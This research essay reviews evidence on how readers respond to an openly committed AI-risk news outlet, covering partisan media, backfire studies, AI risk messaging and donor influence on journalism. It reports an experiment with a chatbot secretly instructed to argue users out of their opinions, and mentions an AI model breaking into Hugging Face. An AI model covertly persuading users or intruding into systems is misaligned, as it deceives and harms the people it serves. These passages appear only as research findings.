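De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that even an outlet from the other political side can persuade readers. They estimate that if Fox's and MSNBC's readers had swapped articles, the gap between the two groups would have shrunk from 16 points to about 10.

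This is good news for an outlet that wants to reach sceptics, but the figures compare Fox with MSNBC, not with an article on another subject. A 3.5-point difference would still appear if the MSNBC article backfired and made Fox's readers 1.5 points more conservative, while the Fox article made them 5 points more conservative. The results also depend on people knowing what they would choose, and between 16% and 19% of those given a free choice picked a different outlet from the one they had named earlier. If sorting people by the outlet they named and by the outlet they picked produced groups whose average opinions differed by as little as one point, the effects could be zero.

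Wittenberg and colleagues, who include all four researchers from the earlier study, dealt with the first problem by comparing each partisan outlet with the Food Network. Their results depended on how they measured people's preferences. People who said they preferred Fox became marginally more liberal after reading MSNBC, and those who said they preferred MSNBC became marginally more conservative after reading Fox. But people whose browsing history was one-sided did not noticeably change their minds after reading the other side. Many of these groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

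The browsing data are probably the better guide to how a sceptic who has followed AI for years will respond. A single forwarded article is unlikely to change her mind, but an experiment with Fox viewers suggests that a month of coverage might.

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) studied what happens when committed viewers watch the other side's news for weeks. In September 2020 they paid 304 regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, while another 459 kept their usual habits (Yale Alumni Magazine, *Changing the channel*). The participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans (CJR, 2022). The researchers regularly quizzed the paid viewers on what CNN had shown.

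These viewers watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week. Their views on some questions shifted by six or seven percentage points, according to Yale Alumni Magazine, though many of the effects seem to have faded. Broockman and Kalla found that the viewers learned much about the subjects CNN covered and became more moderate on them, although a common theory of motivated reasoning had predicted that unwelcome news would push them further away.

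Broockman and Kalla suggest that opposing outlets often report different facts, so people who switch outlets learn things they had not heard before. An AI sceptic who gets her news from optimistic sources may likewise have missed some of the incidents that Transformer covers, though Transformer's coverage is also selective. As CJR points out, CNN filters the news too, so viewers who moved towards its views did not necessarily end up better informed overall.

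People outside the United States have also responded to media from the other side. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) exposed people in Türkiye to opposing online outlets for seven months. Participants read or watched more from those outlets, and their political views became somewhat more moderate.

But AI sceptics aren't paid $15 an hour to read about AI risk. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media are powerful partly because their consumers "don't want to watch alternatives". However, Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that the nonpolitical attractions of partisan channels can lead viewers to habitually watch channels whose slant they don't fully share. Similarly, a lobbyist who thinks AI risk is nonsense might subscribe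 to Transformer because she needs to know what is happening to a bill.

### Readers with no view

Undecided people are the easiest to persuade, but they are unlikely to read an openly committed outlet. In the marijuana experiment, participants who would have chosen the Food Network changed their views about as much as anyone. Wittenberg and colleagues sorted people by how much news they read. Among the third who read the least, news made up less than 7% of the web pages they visited. This group shifted toward the article's position, whether it came from Fox or MSNBC. The researchers found no clear effect on people who read more.

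The same openness means that any gain could be reversed. A newcomer who becomes more worried after reading an article in Transformer might become less worried after reading one in Arena, and neither change would show that she had compared the two arguments.

It is harder to get people with no party preference to read about politics. When participants in the marijuana experiment could choose what to read, 42% of those with no party preference picked the article about groceries, compared with about 30% of Democrats and Republicans.

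Political independents also seem to dislike slant in either direction. Metzger and colleagues found that independents rated the credibility of balanced sources at 2.98 and of slanted ones at 2.38. They rated their willingness to use a source again at 2.38 for balanced sources and 1.77 for slanted ones. Independents rated slanted sources almost as low as partisans rated sources from the opposing side. People with no opinion on the issue itself rated the credibility of balanced stories at 3.32 and of one-sided stories at 2.48.

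If undecided readers react to an outlet's stated view on AI as they do to the politics of Fox or NPR, the outlet will lose much of the audience it could most easily persuade. The comparison may be too harsh, because a political independent can have firm opinions about AI, and "a non-negligible chance" is a much weaker commitment than an established party leaning. The phrase might even sound balanced to someone new to the subject.

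Many undecided people will see an outlet's work only when a supporter shares it. They may then read a claim without seeing the standards page, or perhaps even noticing the outlet's name. In that case, the outlet's stated view would do little to put them off, but it also would not help them correct for the outlet's bias.

### When readers know that persuasion is coming

An outlet that states its view tells readers what kind of argument to expect. Psychologists call this forewarning, and it often makes people harder to persuade. For *Warning, Distraction, and Resistance to Influence* (1965), Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told high-school students that they would hear a talk against letting teenagers drive. Students warned ten minutes ahead were more resistant than those warned just before the talk began. The first group presumably used the time to think of objections.

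Knowing that a speaker intends to persuade can also make people resist, but mainly when they care about the subject. A Macmillan psychology textbook cites a 1979 study by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo for this finding. It also describes an earlier experiment in which participants overheard two graduate students talking in the next room. Participants who thought they were eavesdropping were more likely to change their minds than those who thought the speakers knew they were there, presumably because they saw no reason for the speakers to perform.

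Wendy Wood, one of the psychologists behind the polluted-river experiment, later pooled studies of forewarning with Jeffrey Quinn in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003). Warnings generally made messages less persuasive. But before the message arrived, some people had already moved slightly toward the position they expected to hear, mainly on subjects that mattered little to them. Wood and Quinn argue that people who expect to be persuaded don't want to look gullible, so they adjust their opinion in advance.

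Forewarning should therefore affect informed sceptics most. An investor who opposes AI regulation knows what Transformer is likely to say about a bill and can prepare his objections before reading the article. Readers with no stake in the subject have less reason to resist the article's argument, and those worried about AI already share its concern.

A standards page is also a milder warning than the ones in these experiments, because it discloses the editors' views but not an intention to change readers' minds with the next article. ControlAI, as a campaign, does announce that intention. Most newsletter readers never look at the standards page just before reading an article, and regular subscribers already know the outlet's views, so a formal statement gives them little help in preparing.

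### Do warnings push sceptics the other way?

The best-known evidence that a message can backfire comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In 2005 they gave 130 undergraduates a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some students read a version that added a correction: an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed such weapons than conservatives who didn't.

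Nyhan and Reifler ran a second study in 2006 with 197 people. One article included the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 36% agreed with the claim when the article had no correction, and 67% agreed when it had one. But the weapons correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, and instead moved them toward the truth. Attributing the articles to the New York Times or Fox News made no clear difference. Few conservatives read each version, so chance could have strongly affected these results.

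Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and none of the corrections backfired, even on polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely.

Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested arguments and evidence instead of corrections in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). They challenged, among other work, a famous 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, which had mixed results. As Vallone and colleagues describe it, each side accepted the evidence it liked and criticized the rest, and the two sides ended up further apart.

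Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. One used a nationally representative sample, and the other two used participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly assigned the information participants saw and found no sign of backlash, even under conditions that should have favoured it.

The large experiments are much stronger evidence than the small ones, and the Fox viewers who watched CNN didn't harden their views either. An outlet that warns about AI should therefore expect most sceptics to keep their views or move slightly toward its position.

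This conclusion is firmer for reports of specific events than for forecasts. Wood and Porter corrected factual claims, which are most like a report that a particular model broke into a particular company. Readers have more reason to judge a forecast of catastrophe by its source. A sceptic who thinks an outlet gets things backwards might reasonably treat its alarm as mild evidence of safety, as participants seemed to do with the worst sources in the experiment on valium and coughs. The large experiments don't rule this out, but they suggest that it would take an unusually despised source or an unusually suspicious reader.

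### Losing a sceptic's trust, or making her surer

A warning can backfire without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% both before and after reading an article in Transformer. She may still think less of Transformer and ignore its next article. Or she may become more certain of her estimate, if she once accepted that the true figure could be as high as 10% and now thinks it could hardly be more than 4%. A survey that measured only her estimate would miss both changes.

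In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters trusted Nature less but did not detectably change their view of the candidates, which shows that trust can fall without a backfire. An outlet with a stated view should expect to lose some trust among sceptics in the same way.

The psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found that when people resist a persuasive message and notice that they have done so, they can become more certain of their original opinion. In two later experiments, they varied the expertise of the message's source. Participants read a message that went against their views and argued against it in their heads. They became more certain of those views only when the source had high expertise.

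This may happen because people draw a conclusion from their success in rebutting an argument. A reader who can answer an expert's case may decide that no better case exists, whereas answering an amateur's tells her little. Participants who became surer of their attitudes also formed intentions that matched those attitudes more closely. A legislator who has rebutted an expert's warning might therefore be more willing to vote against a safety bill, even though her view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed.

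The effect appeared only when people thought carefully about the message, so it is unlikely to matter for someone who skims a headline. It could be a real problem for an outlet that writes for policymakers. Such an outlet's expertise is one of its main advantages, but it also makes a successful rebuttal reassuring. The risk is probably greatest when a respected outlet publishes a weak argument and a knowledgeable sceptic finds the flaw.

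## Tests of AI risk messages and of who delivers them

The evidence on partisan news, newspaper endorsements and outspoken scientists applies to AI only if readers respond to messages about AI in the same way. Since 2024, researchers have also tested some AI messages directly, mostly on Americans, who were already uneasy about the technology.

### How worried people already are

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 people, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In February, about two thirds of 5,119 Americans had said AI was moving too fast, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

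Most of this unease is a few years old. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Of those 15 points, 14 came between 2022 and 2023, before Transformer existed, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The question is about daily life, so a person could become much more afraid of a catastrophe without changing her answer.

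The American parties agree on some questions about AI and disagree on others. The table includes figures from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*:

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
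| Not confident that companies will develop AI responsibly | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Not confident that the government can regulate AI effectively | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| The same question about government | 2024 | 54% | 70% | Gottfried and colleagues |

Confidence in the government probably depends on who is president, since the parties reversed positions after the White House changed hands. That doesn't explain why they now also differ about companies, when there was no meaningful gap in 2024. The questions are too different to prove that AI is becoming a partisan issue. For now, an outlet that says only that AI calls for caution agrees with most people in both parties.

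Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were mainly concerned rather than excited, compared with about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, as IT-Online reported. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. Results from American experiments may not hold in countries where people expect the government to deal with the risks.

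### Whom people say they trust

Americans most trust university researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists also did well. This is mildly encouraging for an outlet like Transformer, which falls somewhere between those two groups. But one in five people trusted nobody, and the share was 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact, so an outlet that shares their concern cannot assume they will trust it.

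CARMA, a media-monitoring firm, found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage but were among the least trusted sources on AI, while academics were the most trusted. Fortune (2025) reported on a poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which people were about twice as likely to trust "someone like me" to tell the truth about AI as they were to trust a chief executive or government leader.

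Trust in journalists is harder to measure. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 37% of people worldwide said they trusted the news generally, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* gives news organisations a net trust score of −22, below AI companies at −14, but the survey asked whom Americans trust to use AI responsibly. A reader could dislike the idea of AI-written articles and still believe a reporter's coverage of AI.

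Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, although their views of AI scientists were less political.

### A scientist or a journalist

If people trust scientists more than journalists, the same message should be more persuasive from a scientist. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this with 2,142 Americans and money from a Canadian research council. Participants read a short text about how AI either helps the environment, for example by making buildings more efficient, or harms it by using large amounts of energy. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows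 how far each text moved the average rating from the control group's:

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the texts had a large effect on people's views, while the messenger hardly mattered. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that could easily be chance. Although the texts were only about energy, the negative ones also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity in general.

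This fits the 24hr Nation experiment, in which large differences in trust had little consistent effect on persuasion. But the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so its message also relied on their expertise. Neither messenger had a known view on AI. With roughly 430 people in each of the five groups, the experiment would also probably have missed a difference between messengers much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

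### Extinction or present harms

Critics of outlets that cover existential risk often say that such stories distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, in the first half of 2024. Participants saw five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all read alike.

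The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The best evidence that they distract from those harms came from the second experiment, with 3,000 people, where those who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the estimate was slightly positive.

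Hoes seems to have had little sympathy for warnings of extinction. When she announced the paper, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom", and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that any bias she had would have run against her finding. If people are more credible when they take unexpected positions, this makes the result somewhat more believable.

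The experiments measured what readers worry about, which is only part of the critics' complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that they don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding or regulators' attention. A reader can worry about two risks at once more easily than a newsroom with one reporter can cover both.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that Americans consider present harms more compelling than extinction. They showed each of 1,063 people 15 different sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the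 public on AI risks, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages would help.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it only ranks messages against each other. A warning about extinction could rank last in every set and still increase people's worry, as the headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The ranking is more useful to a campaign choosing a slogan than to a newsroom deciding what to report.

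### A warning from Sam Altman, or an incident

Focus groups in summer 2026 suggest that a concrete event can persuade people who don't believe famous experts. In *dial tests*, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

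By August, the details of how OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face were public, and Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The researchers report "a sizable persuasive effect" and say that warnings about future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

All three executives profit from AI, so their warnings should have been good examples of unexpected positions. Perhaps conservatives thought the executives had another motive, such as making their products sound powerful, or didn't trust them. Belief in a checkable incident depends less on the speaker's motives. An incident is also more concrete than a prediction, which would make it persuasive even to people who never check it.

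But Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it gives no figures for the size of the effect. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, any of which could have helped. For example, the August version openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropped a weak argument about AI making people dumber.

### Sources with a known slant

The most direct evidence on an openly committed speaker comes from a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause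 human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
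| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, as in the experiments with partisan news. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it means very little. Kestin and Soares also found that audience members became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had known only a little about the subject.

The event shows that an open advocate can persuade people, at least when they have chosen to come and hear him. It can't show how much his openness helped or hurt, because there was no control group and no audience heard the same talk from someone whose view they didn't know. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker also helped write up the results.

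An experiment with chatbots gives a better idea of how much a known slant reduces persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct participants' mistaken beliefs. Some participants first read a short message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased toward the other political party. That message reduced the correction by 28% compared with a neutral one, and participants who read it argued back more.

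ChatGPT thus kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect after the accusation. An outlet with a stated view on AI might keep more of its effect, since a view about AI isn't a party label. It might also keep less, because an article can't answer each reader's objections as a chatbot can.

### Open and covert persuasion by chatbots

A mission-driven outlet could be tempted to hide its view if covert persuasion worked better than open persuasion. A large field experiment seems at first to show that it works far worse. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government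 payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation at the end in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
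| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| When researchers measured opinion | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. But the two treatments differed in much more than openness. The open conversation was a sustained argument on a single subject, whereas the covert chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten people and usually made only a passing remark about it to the rest, in a conversation about something else.

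Another part of the experiment suggests that this difference in attention explains much of the gap. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to be either balanced or more positive about it. The positive version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income. Three weeks later, an effect of 0.10 remained. Participants knew the topic, but the chatbot had not told them which side it was on.

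The experiment therefore shows that people can notice a source's bias and still change their minds, but it doesn't show that announcing a view makes a source more persuasive. Participants rated the open chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that discussed an unrelated topic, yet it persuaded them. Users of the covert version, which hid its bias, rated it slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

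Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, paid for this research. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate how dangerous AI persuasion is to democracy. If the funder's worries about AI had shaped the results, one would expect a more alarming conclusion.

### The experiment nobody has run

Nobody appears to have published a test of an outlet that announces its view on AI. The closest study may be the one behind Meijuan Zhang's dataset *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and traditional media, and rated how credible the information was. The study varied the type of source and how visible the risk was, but not whether the source had declared a position.

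The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would invent a news outlet and write two articles about the same AI model, one alarming and one reassuring. Half of each article's readers would first see a line stating the outlet's view, such as Transformer's "non-negligible chance" of transformative AI, and the other half would see a neutral description of the same length. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, as a baseline for checking whether any version backfired. At least a week beforehand, the researchers would ask participants how dangerous they thought AI was, so that they could separate the results for worried, sceptical and undecided readers. Afterwards, they would ask participants about the model, the outlet's honesty, expertise and bias, and whether they wanted to read the outlet again.

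The reassuring article is needed to separate two explanations of why readers discount what an outlet says. If readers trust an outlet less once it has stated a view, both articles should become less persuasive. If they correct for its bias in line with Bayes' rule, the alarming article should become less persuasive, but the reassuring one may become more so. An experiment with only an alarming article would give the same result either way.

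Such an experiment would have to be large. The standard formula for the number of people in each of two groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group.

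A study could reasonably aim to detect a difference of 0.1. The open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36, and the accusation of bias reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%. If an article moved opinion as much as that conversation did, and a stated view reduced its effect by the same proportion, the loss would be 0.28 × 0.36, or about 0.1. But an article would probably persuade people less than a conversation, so the real difference could be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many people.

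With five groups of 1,570, the experiment would need 7,850 participants. To get equally precise results for worried, sceptical and undecided readers separately, it would need 23,550, more than twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments. Researchers could recruit fewer people by adjusting for each person's earlier opinion, which removes some of the random variation. If opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough, although the saving would be smaller within each of the three types of reader, since they are already sorted by opinion.

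## What donor money does to news coverage

Whether readers should believe a donor-funded outlet depends partly on how the money affects its coverage. Studies of newsrooms have found that funders influence which subjects reporters cover, how reporters spend their time and which outlets survive. The studies have found few cases of funders asking for changes to a draft, which is the kind of interference critics often imagine.

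### Few funders edit stories

The broadest evidence comes from a 2023 American survey by the research organisation NORC, with Media Impact Funders, a network of foundations, and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. *Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 129 funders of journalism, 293 nonprofit newsrooms and 138 for-profit newsrooms that had received philanthropic money or training.

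| Newsrooms' answers | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Funders never see stories before publication | 92% | 83% |
| Never considered funders' interests when choosing what to cover | 75% | 78% |
| Increased coverage of a subject known to interest a funder | 19% | 10% |
| Avoided a subject that might conflict with a funder's activities | 1% | 4% |
| Received an offer to fund a particular investigation or series | 36% | 28% |
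| Have a public written policy on disclosing funders | 68% | 14% |

The newsrooms reported these figures themselves, and an editor may find it easier to admit to running extra stories about malaria than to suppressing one about a donor. The respondents were not a random sample, and journalism funders paid for the survey. Still, the newsrooms said donor influence mostly led to extra coverage rather than suppressed stories.

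Many funders have good reason to leave drafts alone. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) draws on 74 interviews from 2017 with representatives of ten foundations, representatives of nine organisations that pass foundation money on to reporters, and 47 people at 13 nonprofit outlets covering international news. The foundations generally did not try to influence content directly. Most wanted to change something in the world, such as health policy, and they often chose outlets that audiences trusted because those outlets' articles would have more effect. A foundation that rewrote the articles would destroy the credibility it was paying for. Such a funder therefore gives up very little by accepting a firewall, provided that it can choose whom to fund and for what.

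### Which subjects get reporters

In the NORC survey, 74% of funders pay for journalism on a specific topic or problem, and 57% fund news on subjects where they also try to change policy or public behaviour. Among private foundations, the second share is about three quarters. Yet 64% of all funders surveyed have no written rules about their own part in grantees' editorial decisions. Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, says that "like most foundations" it mainly supports coverage related to its own priorities, which include education, voting rights and international security.

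DevelopmentAid's *To Support the Guardian to Produce Regular Reporting on Global Health* (2026) lists a typical topic grant. The Gates Foundation's policy and advocacy division gave the Guardian about $3.5 million for three years of reporting on global health and development. The foundation says its media partners have no obligation to cover it or to take particular positions. The Guardian's reporters could therefore criticise every vaccine programme the foundation supports, but the newspaper would probably still publish more about global health than it would without the grant.

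The foundations in the 2019 study most often paid for international news coverage of human trafficking and modern slavery, land and property rights, global health, and development. They gave less to coverage of human rights, humanitarian aid and press freedom. Scott and colleagues also found that outlets were more likely to report events in ways that fit the subjects they were funded to cover. For example, a reporter on a health grant might cover a flood as a story about cholera, while a colleague on a property-rights grant might ask who owned the land.

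Donor money can change news coverage without anyone putting pressure on a journalist. Foundations and newsrooms spend months, and in one case almost three years, looking for what both call "areas of alignment". The newsroom then takes money for work it already wanted to do, so it can truthfully say that the grant did not change its plans. But newsrooms that wanted to do something else get no grant, so the mix of news changes even though no editor has changed her mind.

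### Whom newsrooms hire and train

Almost half of the funders (47%) had paid in the previous year for activities such as training, fellowships and research. In an early example, the Gates Foundation (2004) gave the International Reporting Project $300,000 over three years for global health fellowships, enough for four American journalists a year at about $25,000 each. Fellows can take their knowledge to any later employer, so a small grant might affect coverage for decades. But neither the survey nor the interviews followed fellows into later jobs, so they can't show whether fellows write more about the subject or write about it differently.

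Dependence on grants also affects which journalists stay in the business. Large outlets in the 2019 study hired people with experience in fundraising, marketing and events, while small ones gave this work to their editors. The editor of Humanosphere, which closed in 2017, blamed the site's trouble finding money partly on being a journalist and therefore "temperamentally unsuited" to sales. The International Reporting Project closed the following year. Its deputy director said one reason was that it wanted to spend money on reporting rather than fundraising.

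The outlets that survive tend to be good at courting foundations. Large, well-known organisations have an advantage because they already have the staff to write applications and reports. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025), a review of the research, cites the Shorenstein Center's *Funding the News* (2018), which found that 25 nonprofit news organisations had received eight of every ten dollars of the foundation funding it studied.

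### Stories that fit a grant

Some funders not only choose a subject but also suggest particular stories. In the NORC survey, 42% of funders had offered to fund a specific series or investigation, and 69% of the nonprofit newsrooms that had received such an offer accepted. About two thirds of those that accepted said the project was already on their list. This is somewhat reassuring, but most newsrooms have long lists, and the offer may determine which project comes first.

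When ABC News took its first cash grant from a foundation, the terms included two hour-long specials. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that ABC executives met the head of the Gates Foundation's global health programme "to pick his brain" about what the coverage might include. In CJR's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*, Jessica Huseman, editorial director of the election news site Votebeat, warns against chasing grants that are too specific. She describes newsrooms that take on so many outside projects that they lose sight of why they exist.

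Funders can also change how journalists work. *The New Advertisers* (Ferrucci and Nelson, 2019) draws on interviews with 37 journalists at 30 American nonprofit newsrooms and seven employees of five foundations. All but one of the journalists mentioned grants that came with an expectation that they would use some new technology, such as virtual reality. One said of a tool her newsroom had accepted money to use, "we did it no matter what". Most journalists also described pressure to "engage" the audience, for instance by asking readers what to investigate. Some had to publicise the funder's work at conferences or in trade magazines. Several complained that these duties took time from reporting.

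Newspapers traditionally kept advertisers away from editorial decisions. Ferrucci and Nelson argue that no comparable firewall exists for foundations, because their grants often depend on the newsroom doing something differently. But Nieman Lab (2020) notes that they did not find that foundations pushed journalists toward or away from particular topics. Their study also examined journalists' perceptions rather than published coverage.

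This seems to conflict with the evidence on international news, but the two studies involved different kinds of funder. The foundations Ferrucci and Nelson describe mostly wanted to find a way to save journalism, so they cared about tools and methods. Most funders in the international news study cared about a problem outside journalism. A donor who worries about AI is more like the second group, and would have more reason to care about what a newsroom covers than about whether it uses virtual reality.

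Funders with a cause usually also want evidence of impact, such as a change in policy. Journalists in the 2019 study did not generally object to this in principle, though many found impact hard to measure. Together with tight budgets, the demand pushed newsrooms towards long, explanatory articles on neglected subjects and away from breaking news. Asking for impact also gives a newsroom goals somewhat like a campaign's. An editor has a reason to prefer an article that leads to a hearing in Congress over one that calms readers if only the first helps to renew a grant.

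### What newsrooms leave unsaid about a funder

A story's funding may matter to how the audience should judge it even if the funder has no say in the reporting. In 2013 the American public broadcaster PBS began "Pension Peril", a series on the cost of public employees' pensions, without telling viewers that it was funded by a $3.5 million grant from the foundation of John Arnold, a billionaire active in pension policy. According to CJR, the journalist David Sirota condemned the arrangement. The station responsible said that the foundation had never tried to direct the reporting, but announced less than three months after the series began that it would return the money. Even if the reporting was fully independent, viewers had not known that somebody with a position in the debate had paid for the subject to be on the air.

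Outlets are also inconsistent about disclosure when a funder becomes the news. In the NORC survey, 45% of nonprofit newsrooms had covered one of their funders or partners, and 71% of those mentioned the relationship in every story. Among for-profit newsrooms, the figures were 28% and 44%. Some newsrooms can't easily name the donor because the money comes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity or financial institution that doesn't have to reveal who contributed. About three quarters of the nonprofits had received money this way, and only 22% of those named both the fund and the donor. Kappan, which covers education, notes that the Gates Foundation sometimes publishes more details about its grants than the education news sites that receive them do.

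Sometimes a whole story is missing. Washington Monthly quotes Inside Philanthropy making this point about American schools, where private money has great influence. The specialist publications most likely to question that influence take foundation money themselves. The column adds, fairly, that this doesn't show whether the money has affected their coverage. Only 1% of nonprofit newsrooms admitted to avoiding a subject, but newsrooms can't report avoiding investigations that nobody thought of.

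### Depending on one donor

Hardly anyone has checked whether donor money changes what outlets publish. Lincoln, who found a "dearth" of such research, suggested comparing how foundation-funded and advertising-funded newsrooms cover the same subject. The closest thing to such a test is a year-long study of IRIN, a humanitarian news agency that changed funders.

The United Nations had run IRIN since the 1990s, but closed the project at the end of 2014 after disputes over editorial freedom. The Jynwel Foundation, which belonged to the financier Jho Low, then pledged IRIN $25 million. For *Donor power and the news* (2017), Scott, Bunce and Wright analysed everything IRIN published in English from November 2014 to November 2015, conducted 25 interviews and observed 47 editorial meetings.

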